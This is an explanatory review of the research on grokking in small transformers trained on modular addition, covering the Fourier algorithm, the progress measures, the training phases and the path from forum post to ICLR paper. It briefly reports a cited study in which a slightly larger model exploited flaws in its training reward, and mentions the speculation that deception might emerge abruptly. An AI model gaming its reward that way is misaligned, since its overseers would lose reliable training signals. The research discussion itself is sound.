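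Some of the tests also build in the right answer. Keeping only waves in a + b averages the scores over all 113 pairs that share a sum, then drops most frequencies. This would clean up the scores of almost any network that is usually right, whichever algorithm it ran. The test on the logits is fairer, since the 40 waves it keeps can also express functions of a alone, of b alone or of a − b. Its result supports the algorithm because five of the 56 frequencies are enough for the network to answer with near certainty.

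A small remainder can also contribute to the answer. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs. The second-largest frequency in a neuron is almost always twice the main one, such as 24 in a neuron whose main frequency is 12. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the dial, the main frequency barely separates the right answer from the others. Yip and colleagues derived that the doubled frequency adds to the right answer's lead in just those cases. They found the doubling in around 84% of neurons across 151 networks trained from different seeds. No such pattern is known to matter in the mainline network, where deleting the remainder lowered the loss, but a lower average loss doesn't establish that the remainder did nothing.

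### Other seeds, sizes and amounts of data

The evidence so far comes from a single trained network, but the findings clearly replicate in other networks of this design. Nanda and colleagues repeated the main tests on four more networks, trained with the same settings but different seeds. Waves in a + b again explained most of the variance in the weighted sums of neurons (92.7 to 99.3%). Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 to 74%.

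They then varied the design. Some networks were trained on 40 to 90% of the pairs, some had two layers, and some added modulo 53 or 109. In six others, they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off each neuron with a fixed probability p during training. The table gives the range across the runs of each kind. "Logits" is the variance in the logits that the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) explains, and "Neurons" is the average for the weighted sums of neurons.

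| Networks | Runs | Key frequencies | Logits | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–90% of pairs in training | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| Modulo 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| Modulo 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |

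The networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay. All but one of them fit the algorithm at least as well as the mainline network did, so the algorithm doesn't depend on grokking.

The exception is the network trained on 80% of the pairs. The formula explains only 63.9% of the variance in its logits, although it answers more than 99.95% of unseen pairs correctly. The group lists just two key frequencies for this network, 38 and 41, and doesn't explain the poor fit. Two such waves of equal strength would put the right answer only 0.15 ahead of the candidate three places away, compared with a gap of 2.4 for the mainline network's five waves. To reach its loss of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ with only two waves, the network would have to multiply them by something like 100, and weight decay works against that. It seems more likely that the network also uses frequencies the group missed.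 They chose the key frequencies by looking for "nontrivial" coefficients in the matrix to the logits, which depends partly on judgement.

The dropout networks are a more serious problem. The waves are still visible in their logits, but their embeddings are not concentrated on a few frequencies. These embeddings have Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other networks in the table. The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies have equal amounts and approaches 1 when a few have nearly everything. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout networks need longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. The networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 are also worse at the task, with around 99.6% accuracy.

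The group concludes that every network trained with weight decay that generalised correctly uses "some variation" of the algorithm. This wording leaves out the dropout networks and is loose enough to cover the 80% network. The conclusion rests largely on fits to the logits and to the weighted sums of neurons. The same kind of fit reached 98% in a network that adds in a different way, so the table is good evidence that these networks end up with waves in a + b, but weaker evidence that they all multiply in the same way to get them.

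### What "fully reverse engineer" leaves out

In one version of the abstract, Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". In the ICLR proceedings version, they say they have shown that it is "possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". The second claim is stronger because a trained network may contain things that are not part of its algorithm, and the mainline network contains several.

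The sixth frequency in the embedding, 31, is the least harmful because the later layers hardly use it. Nanda noticed some competition between frequencies 25 and 31 from epoch 12,000 to 14,000, which may be related.

The 79 neurons outside the clusters matter more. Most of them are active on every input. Balcells replaced the other 433 with their key-frequency terms and measured the loss over all pairs with and without the 79. The loss was 1.87 × 10⁻⁷ with them and six times as high, 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, without them. An always-active neuron can only pass on a weighted sum of its inputs. One guess, given how little the direct route contributes, is that attention has already computed the products and these neurons carry them to the logits.

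Nanda also continued the training run to 50,000 epochs. Around epoch 43,000, the "=" position began to attend significantly to itself, the training loss fell a little, and the test loss rose. He supposed that another circuit was developing but did not investigate it, and he used a snapshot from before the change. The published account therefore describes the network at epoch 40,000. One of its simplifying assumptions, that "=" does not attend to itself, stops holding about 3,000 epochs later.

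He also could not say why the network used these five frequencies, or why it used five. Both seemed arbitrary to him. Yip and colleagues have since provided some support for this from their 151 networks, most of which had three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. No one has yet explained how a particular set of starting weights leads to a particular set of frequencies.

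Nanda also did not know how the network stores the training pairs it memorised, although the group can delete this memorised remainder and measure the effect. He listed the question among the problems for others to work on.

Despite these gaps, the claim about the algorithm's main steps holds up fairly well, with one large exception. Yip and colleagues, including Lawrence Chan, who also co-wrote the ICLR paper, object that the paper treats the MLP layer as a black box. It describes the waves that go in and come out, and establishes the link between them by running the layer on every possible input. Yip and colleagues propose judging an explanation by how much computation it takes to check it. By this standard, running the layer on every input counts as no understanding, because anyone could do that without an explanation.

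Checking all 12,769 input pairs is the surest way to establish that the neurons produce the products. But the same check would work just as well on a lookup table, so it can't explain why the layer works. Yip and colleagues derived such an explanation for their own networks with fixed attention, and used it to bound the error of the MLP layer's output from the weights alone. The guaranteed bounds were 48 to 70% of the output's typical size, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. They attribute the difference to what they still don't understand about the layer.

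## Measuring hidden progress during training

The evidence so far concerns the finished mainline network, but Nanda and colleagues had also saved copies of its weights during training. Once they knew which five frequencies the final network used, they could check how much each earlier copy relied on them. The loss curves don't show this, because for about 8,000 epochs the training loss stays low and the test loss stays high.

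Nanda's group wanted progress measures as Barak and colleagues used the term, meaning metrics causally linked to the sudden jump in test performance. They built theirs from the ablations that had confirmed the algorithm, whereas Barak's group had worked from a proof about what training amplifies in parity networks.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Both measures apply the earlier test on the logits to a saved copy of the network. The test is to take the Fourier transform of the 113 tables of logits, set some of the waves to zero, transform the tables back and compute the loss.

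Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss removes only the key frequencies and is computed on just the training pairs.

Two imaginary networks show why this separates generalising from memorising. The first is a pure lookup table that raises the right answer's logit by 15 on each training pair and leaves every other logit at zero. Its isolated values are spread over all the frequencies, so the five key ones hold very little of the table. Removing those five lowers the 15 by only about 0.4, and the network still gets its training pairs right. Keeping only those five leaves a logit of about 0.4, which is hardly better than guessing. The second network runs only the Fourier multiplication algorithm, so removing the key frequencies ruins its answers and keeping only them preserves its answers.

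| | Only memorises | Only generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Test loss | High | Near 0 |
| Restricted loss | Close to 4.73 (guessing) | Near 0 |
| Excluded loss | Near 0 | About 4.73 |

Excluded loss is the more informative of the two in the middle of training because it distinguishes between networks that have the same training loss. Nanda and Lieberum found that their early version of restricted loss was almost identical on training pairs and unseen pairs. If memorised answers had contributed to it, the loss would have been lower on the training pairs.

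The group also tracked two simpler quantities. One, added by Lawrence Chan, is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier norms, which rises as the embedding or the neuron-to-logit matrix becomes concentrated on fewer frequencies. The other is the sum of all the squared weights, which weight decay pushes down.

### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the mainline run into three phases, after which little changes for a long time.

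| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | Nearly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | Rises | Falls | Falls sharply |

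During memorisation, excluded loss and training loss fall together, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. The weights grow a lot at this stage because the loss pushes them up much harder than weight decay pulls them down.

Nanda and Lieberum noticed a further sign of this imbalance. When a network multiplies by one matrix and then another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the result unchanged, and the sum of squares is smallest when the two matrices are equally large. In the mainline network, the matrices of the MLP layer first outgrew the others, then shrank to match them between epochs 1,000 and 3,000. Weight decay, which favours equal sizes, apparently had little effect until then. The early growth of the MLP matrices may also mean that most of the memorising happened in that layer.

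The second phase is not visible in ordinary loss curves. Training loss stays flat while excluded loss climbs steadily, so the network still fits the same training pairs, but by an increasingly different method. By epoch 7,000, some 2,000 epochs before the test loss moves, the embedding is already concentrating on a few frequencies. The weights shrink throughout, which suggests to the group that weight decay drives the change.

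During the cleanup phase, weight decay quickly removes the weights that hold memorised answers. The sine and cosine waves alone now give the correct answers to the training pairs high probability, so shrinking those weights barely raises the training loss. The test loss also falls sharply during this phase.

The jump in test accuracy that made grokking famous comes after the network has built a circuit that can add. The group also measured accuracy with only the key frequencies kept, and found that this restricted network could generalise before the full network did. Noise from memorisation had kept the full network from generalising sooner.

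Removing noise gradually can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose the waves give the right answer a fixed lead over the other 112 candidates, while leftovers from memorisation add a random amount to every score. If the lead equals the standard deviation of the noise, the right answer scores highest on about 8% of unseen pairs. This rises to about half when the lead is two and a half times the standard deviation, and to about 99% when it is five times.

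However, the claim that the circuit is complete before the jump needs some qualification. The circuit existed well before then, but it was still growing stronger while the noise disappeared. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the point where grokking begins. According to the post, restricted loss falls most steeply from epoch 8,000 to 12,000 and test loss from 9,000 to 13,000, so restricted loss leads by perhaps a thousand epochs, with a large overlap.

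The four networks with other seeds went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

### The case against a random walk

Excluded loss rose for some 8,000 epochs before the jump, which is evidence against Millidge's proposal that grokking is a random walk. In a random walk, the network would make no particular progress until it found a solution that generalises by chance, so excluded loss should have stayed close to training loss until shortly before the jump. There was also no batch noise to drive the walk.

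Nanda and Lieberum consider the blind-search hypothesis disproved. Movement towards the endpoint would not disprove it alone, because even a random path approaches its own endpoint when measured against it afterwards. But a random path would not be expected to produce similar curves in five separate runs, or to coincide with a steady fall in the weights. The finding therefore rules out blind search fairly decisively. It does not show what drives the network towards the solution, but the group's experiments with data and regularisation provide evidence on that question.

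### How much data, and which modulus

Nanda and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the 12,769 pairs. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, taking longer the less data they had, and those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately. All of the networks fitted their training pairs at about the same speed, whatever their share of the data.

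The group argues that a lookup table needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas an algorithm needs the same weight however many examples it covers. Above some number of examples, the algorithm therefore needs less weight than the table. In their account, grokking happens just above that number, where the difference is small. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some later studies built their explanations around such a threshold, which they called the "critical dataset size". It is hard to be sure that the networks trained on 20% of the examples were below the threshold, since they may only have needed more than 40,000 epochs to grok.

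Changing the modulus gave a less tidy picture:

| Modulus | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | 1 | Never generalised |
| 53 | 30% | about 840 | 5 | Grokked |
| 109 | 30% | about 3,560 | 1 | Grokked |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | about 8,000 or 16,000 | 1 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 20% | about 32,000 | 1 | Generalised immediately |
| 401 | 30% | about 48,000 | 0.3 to 8 | Generalised immediately |

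For modulus 53, the group suggests that a table of 840 answers is so small that only strong weight decay favours the algorithm over memorisation. For modulus 401, they point to the much larger number of training pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because a network trained on 16,000 pairs modulo 401 had four times as many examples as the mainline network and still never generalised. Presumably weight decay also penalises the algorithm more as the modulus grows, since the network has to place 401 numbers on its circles instead of 113. In that case, the share of the table used for training matters as well as the number of pairs. If networks can grok modulus 401, they probably do so when trained on between 10 and 20% of the table, a range the group did not test.

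### Weight decay, dropout and L1

Without weight decay, the group's one-layer network memorised the training data but did not generalise. Excluded loss did not rise either, so the network apparently never began to build the circuit. This is about as close as the experiments come to showing that the rise in excluded loss and the sudden generalisation have a common cause.

The appendix on weight decay states that smaller amounts lead to slower grokking, but the average times it gives show the opposite: around 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. The caption to the plots repeats the statement, and in the post a network with a weight decay of 0.01 took 60 times as long to grok as one with 1, so the group most likely swapped the times for 0.3 and 3.

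Nanda and Lieberum conclude that the strength of weight decay affects only how quickly a network generalises. Any amount of decay above zero favours the algorithm over the lookup table, as long as the algorithm needs less weight to reach the same training loss. The results for modulus 53 seem to conflict with this view, because networks failed to generalise with a decay of 1 but generalised with a decay of 5. The networks with weaker decay might have generalised with more training. If not, the strength of weight decay sometimes determines whether a network generalises, as well as when.

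Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with other kinds of regularisation, using three seeds for each setting. All three networks grokked at a dropout rate of 0.2, as did all three at 0.5. None grokked with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss. They speculate that weight decay and dropout both spread a computation over many neurons, as the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires, while L1 concentrates it in a few.

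The dropout result matters more because it means grokking doesn't depend on weight decay specifically. The L1 result is weaker evidence because the group tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and added the penalty to the loss, whereas AdamW applies weight decay separately. A smaller penalty might have given a different result.

However, networks in the OpenAI division run and the Apple experiments grokked without any regularisation. The group guesses that slingshots do the same job as a regulariser in these cases. Many of the group's own one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots aren't necessary when weight decay is present.

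Nanda and Lieberum traced the slingshots in their setup to rounding. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest nonzero loss the software can compute is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Once a network fits its data well enough, the loss on some training pairs rounds to zero, and those pairs no longer affect the weights. The network then begins to get them wrong, and the loss spikes. Computing the loss in 64 bits fixed this. But networks trained on small batches still had occasional spikes in 64 bits, so rounding is not the only cause.

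### Phase changes

The post describes grokking as a phase change plus regularisation plus limited data. A phase change is a stretch of training in which a network quickly becomes good at something after a long time with little improvement. Modular addition has one even when memorising plays no part. In a network trained on 95% of the pairs, the training loss and the test loss drop abruptly together. Limiting the data lets the network memorise first, and regularisation ensures that it goes on to learn a solution that generalises.

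If the formula is right, it should be possible to produce grokking on demand from any task with a phase change. Nanda and Lieberum tried this with the addition of five-digit numbers. A one-layer transformer that received new random sums at every step had no gap between training and test loss, but its loss curve was bumpy. Each of the six digits in the answer had its own sudden drop. (The two leading digits usually came first. This is odd, because the last digit is the only one that never involves a carry.)

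They then gave the network only 700 sums, and it grokked. Its training loss levelled off at 3 × 10⁻⁸ and its test loss at 0.2, so it generalised imperfectly. There are ten billion possible sums of this kind, so the network can't have been filling small gaps in a nearly complete table, as one might suspect with modular addition. Grokking also occurred with 512 examples each on two other tasks, continuing a repeated stretch in a random sequence and picking out the single number above nine in a sequence.

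This is good support for the formula, but the 700 was not a prediction. Nanda found the crossing point by hand, by trying larger and smaller amounts of data. In a later comment on the post, he called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" and noted that slightly more or less data makes a network generalise or memorise immediately.

More speculatively, the post suggests that phase changes happen because a circuit has several parts that are useful only together. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and the right value is 1. The gradient for u is then proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both weights start at 0.01, their product is 0.0001 and they barely change at first. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the product reaches 0.01 after 2.3 units of time, 0.5 after 4.6 and 0.99 after 6.9. Almost all of the visible improvement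 comes in the second half, although both weights were growing at a steady percentage rate from the start. Memorising presumably needs less coordination between parts, so it starts sooner.

Nanda and Lieberum extend this to large networks, speculating that every circuit forms in a phase change and that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many small drops. The results for individual digits in five-digit addition fit this picture, but that is a toy task.

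A reader with the username dsj proposed a more mundane cause, the optimiser, but later withdrew the argument. In dsj's example, a network can fit 100 training examples either with 100 separate weights or with one shared weight. dsj argued that plain gradient descent would move mostly towards the shared weight. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, so it would move all 101 at the same speed, memorise about half of the data, and turn to the shared weight only when weight decay took effect. However, AdamW also evens out how strongly the loss resists weight decay in each direction, and the network never grokked in simulations of the example.

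### Why a weak circuit grows

Daniel Kokotajlo asked the hardest question in the comments on the post, which was why the generalising circuit would grow early in training, when it is too weak to produce answers. Strengthening the circuit takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. The network could compensate by shrinking the weights that hold memorised answers, but then the training loss should rise, because the circuit isn't ready to take over.

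Nanda replied that he thought the network does weaken the memorised part at the same time, which he found very surprising. He pointed to excluded loss, which rises smoothly as the network comes to depend on the waves, but added that he hadn't looked closely enough to be confident. The rise is evidence that the weakening happens, but it doesn't explain why.

According to the post, the push towards lower loss and the pull of weight decay balance overall after memorisation, but not in every direction. Both forces favour changes that let the network fit the same data with smaller weights. The post gives the example of a network that treats a + b and b + a as the same sum, and so has only half as much to store.

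Because logits are sums, the circuit can take over each answer gradually. If the waves add a hundredth of the lead that the right answer needs, the memorised part can shrink by a hundredth without changing the training loss. A wave in a + b does this for all 3,830 training pairs, while a memorised answer helps only one, so the exchange can reduce the total weight even when the circuit is very weak. This does not explain where the first faint waves come from. Nanda favours the idea that the random starting weights already contain rough fragments of useful circuits, which training then amplifies. His favourite evidence is Eric Michaud's observation that the untrained embedding already looks somewhat like a circle when viewed along the two main directions of the finished embedding. Nanda conceded that it is hard to distinguish such a fragment from one that arose by chance in the first 200 training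 steps.

Another commenter, Ben, imagined a network that stores known answers in a library and has a separate method of guessing, which it uses only for pairs not in the library. The guesses would improve unseen until they were good enough to make the library redundant. Excluded loss counts against this because it rises thousands of epochs before the jump in the mainline run. It is measured only on training pairs, which would all be in the library, so damaging the guessing method shouldn't affect it.

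### Known only in hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss both require knowing the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analyzing the trained network. These frequencies differ from seed to seed, so someone watching a new run would not know which to keep or remove until after the network had grokked. This is a serious defect in measures meant to reveal progress in advance.

To avoid relying on the key frequencies, the group computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. While the network only memorises, removing any one frequency does little harm, so the maximum stays near the training loss. It rises as soon as the network starts to depend on any frequency. The group reports that the curves look broadly similar but doesn't show them. The Gini coefficients don't require the key frequencies either.

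This answers the objection for new runs on the same task. But computing the measure requires knowing that networks solve modular addition with waves, which the group learned from a network that had already grokked. Nobody could compute such a measure for a task that hasn't been reverse-engineered.

The measures also don't predict when the jump will come, whereas Barak's did for parities. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them forecast it. A rising excluded loss shows that a circuit is forming, but the time from then until the jump varied between seeds, and no known value of any of the four measures marks when test accuracy will jump.

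## From forum post to conference paper and standard exercise

The earlier forum post was mainly about phase changes, but the ICLR paper is named after its progress measures. Between the two versions, three more people joined Nanda and Lieberum, and the group analysed more than thirty additional networks and rebuilt the argument around a different claim.

### A holiday project

Lieberum first reproduced grokking on modular subtraction, found that a single layer without LayerNorm was enough to produce it, and noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic. Nanda did most of the remaining work. He worked out the algorithm, tracked its development during training, and connected grokking to phase changes.

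Nanda had left Anthropic a few months earlier, after working there on transformer circuits with Chris Olah. In *Interlude*, a short notice on his website, he described the analysis as his first interesting results since he began "poking around at some independent research". He admitted in the post that he got interested in the problem while on holiday and thought up its relevance to AI safety only afterwards.

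He told AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to see what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine his explanation. The algorithm seemed obvious to him only in hindsight. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently.

The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022, with a link to a Colab notebook, a web document with code that readers can run in their browsers. Nanda regarded the notebook as the paper and the post as a summary, which had an estimated reading time of 43 minutes on the forum. He invited feedback of all kinds, including "cases for why Colab notebooks are a terrible format for papers".

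### Five authors

The conference paper lists its authors' contributions. Nanda found the algorithm, the main evidence for it, restricted and excluded loss, and the three phases of training. Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, did much of the framing and technical writing, and analysed how far the results held in other networks. Jess Smith ran experiments with different seeds, architectures and training settings. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, edited the text and suggested building the paper around progress measures.

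The paper was under review at ICLR when Nanda gave the AXRP interview. In January 2023, the group posted it on arXiv, where most machine-learning researchers share their papers. ICLR lists it as an oral presentation and among the top 25% of papers.

### What changed

| | Post (August 2022) | Paper (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead claim | Grokking is really about phase changes | Reverse-engineering can uncover progress measures |
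| Loss with only the key waves kept | "Trig loss" | "Restricted loss" |
| Excluded loss | Removes one key frequency | Removes all five |
| Stages of training | Five, partly overlapping | Three, followed by a stable period |
| Regularisation | Weight decay | Weight decay, dropout and L1 |
| Speculation about causes | Main text | Appendix |

The post makes three key claims, which concern, in order, phase changes, the algorithm, and the algorithm's gradual development during training. Nanda didn't think he had fully explained grokking. He wrote that he had reduced his confusion about grokking to his confusion about phase changes.

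The paper starts instead from emergence, the abrupt appearance of new abilities as networks grow or train for longer. It cites Steinhardt's earlier work on the subject, an essay and a co-written study in which enlarging a model by as little as 30% could lead it to exploit flaws in the reward it was trained on. The question is now whether some underlying quantity changes smoothly even when an ability appears abruptly, and modular addition is a case study in finding one.

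This framing gives readers who have no interest in grokking a reason to care about the work, but it also sets a harder test, predicting when a jump will come, which the measures don't meet. Nanda agreed when Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem. He said that submitting the paper had forced the group to craft a narrative, and he seems to have found this one less compelling than others, though better suited to academic tastes.

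He had tried a crude forecast. He treated the logits from each saved copy of the network as one long list of numbers, found the two directions in which those lists varied most over the run, and extended the path the network had followed. As he remembered it, the method predicted at epoch 8,000 that the network would grok at epoch 11,000, and it grokked at about 10,500. But the forecast worked only if he calculated the two directions from the whole run, including the part he was trying to predict.

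### The measures and the stages

Trig loss changed little apart from its name, but excluded loss changed more. The post's version measures how much the network depends on a single wave, while the paper's version removes all the key frequencies, which separates memorising from generalising more sharply. The paper keeps the older version in a footnote, as the variant that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies.

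The post divides training as follows:

- memorisation, up to epoch 1,000;
- interpolation between the two solutions, from 1,000 to 9,000;
- generalisation, from 8,000 to 12,000;
- cleaning up noise, from 9,000 to 13,000;
- stability, from 13,000 onwards.

Nanda had placed the circuit's own phase change in a separate generalisation stage, which the paper does not have. The paper places the jump in test accuracy during the cleanup phase and states that the circuit forms "well before" the jump.

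The post's overlapping stages fit the curves better than three sharply separated phases do, though separate phases are easier to remember. Nanda more or less conceded the overlap on the AXRP podcast, where he called the distinction between forming the circuit and cleaning up "not perfectly pure".

### From to-do list to appendix

Much of the new experimental work addressed questions the post had left open. Nanda and Lieberum had suggested training the network with many random seeds, because Nanda had looked at several models but not exhaustively. They had also asked what other forms of regularisation would do, and listed using only weight decay as a limitation. Chan and Smith tested both, and also varied the network's depth, the modulus and the share of pairs used in training.

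These additions make the paper considerably stronger than the post, which left open the possibility that Nanda had picked an unusually tidy network. The later results make that unlikely, even though the fits were poor for dropout and for the network trained on 80% of the pairs.

The speculation went the other way, from the body of the post to Appendix E. Most of it concerns a puzzle about circuits whose parts are useful only together. An induction head needs another attention head that passes on information about the previous symbol. If neither head helps without the other, training has no obvious reason to build either one. Nanda considered three ways in which it might happen:

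- The random starting weights contain faint versions of both parts, and training amplifies them.
- The weights wander until they stumble on a half-formed circuit.
- One part is useful by itself and develops first, as a light-sensitive membrane may have come before the lens of the eye.

The network learns to continue a repeated stretch in a random sequence, which counts against the third explanation, at least as a complete account. Because the symbols are random, knowing the previous one doesn't help predict the next unless the network can also find the earlier copy. Nanda thought a long random walk was unlikely to find such a complicated circuit, and favoured the first explanation.

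He called this a lottery-ticket explanation, after a well-known hypothesis about why large networks train well. Filan objected that the original lottery-ticket experiments didn't establish that training merely uncovers a circuit already present at the start. In those experiments, researchers trained a network, kept only the connections whose weights had ended up largest, reset those to their starting values and trained them again. This showed only that the reduced network learned faster than the full one had. Nanda replied that he hadn't read the lottery-ticket paper properly when he wrote his first version. He had since also noticed that the experiments select individual weights, whereas a transformer spreads a quantity such as a sine wave over many of them. The appendix still calls the lottery-ticket hypothesis the "most explanatory" of the three.

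The paper has no section on the post's conjecture that phase changes are everywhere, or on its suggestion that dangerous abilities such as deception might therefore appear with little warning. Instead, it has an appendix on how progress measures might one day work for large models. One possibility is to reverse-engineer a small model and use the findings to design measures for a larger one. Another is to find measures that don't depend on the task.

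### Caveats lost in the rewrite

The post marks its sections with an "epistemic status", a forum custom in which writers say how confident they are in what follows. Nanda was "pretty confident" about the reverse-engineering but less confident about why the circuit develops as it does, and he warned that his explanation of grokking could be completely wrong. The paper still describes the evidence for its speculations as only suggestive, but it omits two of the post's more specific caveats.

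One difference between the post and the paper concerns the repeated-sequence task. In a footnote to the post, Nanda wrote that he had not verified that the network forms an induction circuit of the kind he described. He inferred that some such combination of heads must exist because a single head could not perform the task. The paper states without qualification that the network forms an induction circuit.

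The other caveat concerns excluded loss. It is computed on training pairs, but finding the waves to remove requires the logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the unseen ones. Nanda noted in the post that the measure therefore technically depends on the test data too. He thought that fitting the waves on the training pairs alone would probably work as well. This hardly threatens the result, but someone copying the method ought to know about it.

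Two errors that don't affect the argument also survived review. In the main text, the first trigonometric identity multiplies cos(wa) by itself instead of by cos(wb). An appendix lists the value of the frequency-52 wave at a distance of 16 from the right answer as −0.56 instead of −0.65.

### What the forum contributed

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben left the most probing comments on the post. Kokotajlo asked why a weak circuit would grow, and Ben suggested that the network might keep its guesses separate from its memorised answers. Nanda replied to Ben that memorisation is probably not all or nothing. He pictured the network fitting a messy curve to all the training pairs at once, with each added weight slightly improving the fit, but he hadn't tested this.

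The objection that lasted longest was dsj's argument that phase changes are an artefact of AdamW. dsj withdrew it on 19 January 2023, the month the paper appeared on arXiv.

In the simulations that dsj added, AdamW kept the memorising weights smaller than the shared one when the batches were ten random examples, because the memorising weights had noisier gradients. But this happened from the beginning, with no later jump.

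When Filan asked him about the argument, Nanda replied that the general rule in dsj's example sits in one weight, so an optimiser that adjusts weights one at a time can treat it specially, whereas the waves in modular addition are spread over many weights.

The optimiser may still matter. Nanda believed that grokking also happens with plain gradient descent, but he was relying on a collaborator's experiment, which he recalled had run into difficulties. The post lists the question as open and mentions a practical obstacle. Once a network has memorised its data, the loss may be around 10⁻⁷, and the steps of plain gradient descent shrink with it. Adam rescales its steps, so a fair comparison would need a much higher learning rate for plain gradient descent.

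Another reader, Gunnar Zarncke, asked whether grokking was related to sudden insight in people. Nanda guessed that the two might be alike in how useful explanations reinforce themselves, but doubted that people usually reach insight by looking at the same examples repeatedly. Another commenter asked about double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. Nanda wasn't convinced that it was related to grokking, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

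A reader called deepthoughtlife proposed an experiment in which a model trains repeatedly on a small part of the data until it groks, then trains once on the much larger remainder. Nanda didn't know of anyone who had tried this. He expected that no single amount of data would suit every circuit in a realistic task, since each would have its own threshold.

The user orthonormal called the post "some of the most significant alignment work I've seen in recent years", a judgement that Nanda said he didn't share. The same comment led to a visible correction in the post, which had originally stated that test loss stays low while the network moves from memorising to generalising. The puzzle is that test loss stays high during this transition.

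### Nanda's verdict on publishing

In the forum's annual review, users look back at posts from an earlier year, and Nanda used it to assess his own. In his self-review, he was proud of the work and fairly unenthusiastic about academic publishing. ICLR was his first serious experience of peer review, and he wasn't sure what to conclude from it.

He thought the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he credited this largely to Chan's skill. It had also made the work look more legitimate and easier to cite. The drawbacks were that the process was tedious, mostly for Chan, and that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix.

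Nanda thought much of the project's value came from drawing people into mechanistic interpretability, and he guessed that less than half of that value came from publishing at ICLR. He gave more credit to Twitter, where the work had received about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views. The paper had received more than 100 citations in under a year, but he called a decent share of them "semi-fake" because people cite it merely to show that the field exists. He preferred to count papers that would not have been written without it, and named four that built on it substantially, including *The Clock and the Pizza*. At least one researcher he mentored had entered the field because of the work.

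These are an author's impressions of his own success, and we can't know how the work would have fared without the conference. Comparing the two texts suggests that he may undervalue what the academic version added, including evidence that the algorithm appears repeatedly across networks. However, the post already contained the algorithm and most of the evidence for it, so readers who saw only the post missed little of the discovery itself.

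### The recipe

Later researchers could copy the procedure as well as the result. It has five steps:

1. Choose a small task with exact answers and few enough inputs to run them all.
2. Find a basis, meaning a way of rewriting the network's internal quantities, in which they become simple.
3. Work out an algorithm from what appears there, then remove parts of the computation in that basis and check that performance changes as the algorithm predicts.
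4. Apply the same removals to copies of the network saved during training, and plot the results.
5. Repeat the analysis with other seeds and other designs.

The second step needs the most insight. For modular addition, the striped patterns in the activations suggested waves, and the Fourier transform was already a standard tool for analyzing those. A different task may need a different basis, and the recipe includes no method for finding it.

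The Fourier basis clarifies the embedding and the logits but obscures the MLP layer between them. ReLU acts on a neuron's value separately for each pair of inputs. To follow it in terms of waves, one has to turn the waves back into a table of values, replace the negative values with zero and transform the table again. This difficulty may be part of why the MLP layer remained the weakest point of the explanation.

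In the third step, the group ran the network on all 12,769 pairs, collected the results in a table, and removed waves from the table. They did not change the inputs or interrupt the network while it was processing one. On AXRP, Nanda called this "a kind of weird thing to do" and thought it reasonable to object. Using the table this way also limits the method to tasks whose inputs can all be listed.

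Nanda described a broader version of the recipe in the same interview. A researcher starts with something puzzling about neural networks, trains a small network that shows it, reverse-engineers that network completely, and uses the result to explain the puzzle. He saw the same approach in Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, which uses tiny networks to study how a model can store more features than it has neurons.

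Some researchers have used progress measures without reverse-engineering the network. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, a 2024 workshop paper by Golechha, proposes three measures for classifiers trained on real-world data. One is the sparsity of the network's activations, which can be computed without knowing the algorithm the network learned. This avoids the most laborious part of the original method, but the measure doesn't identify which computation is growing.

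### A first project for newcomers

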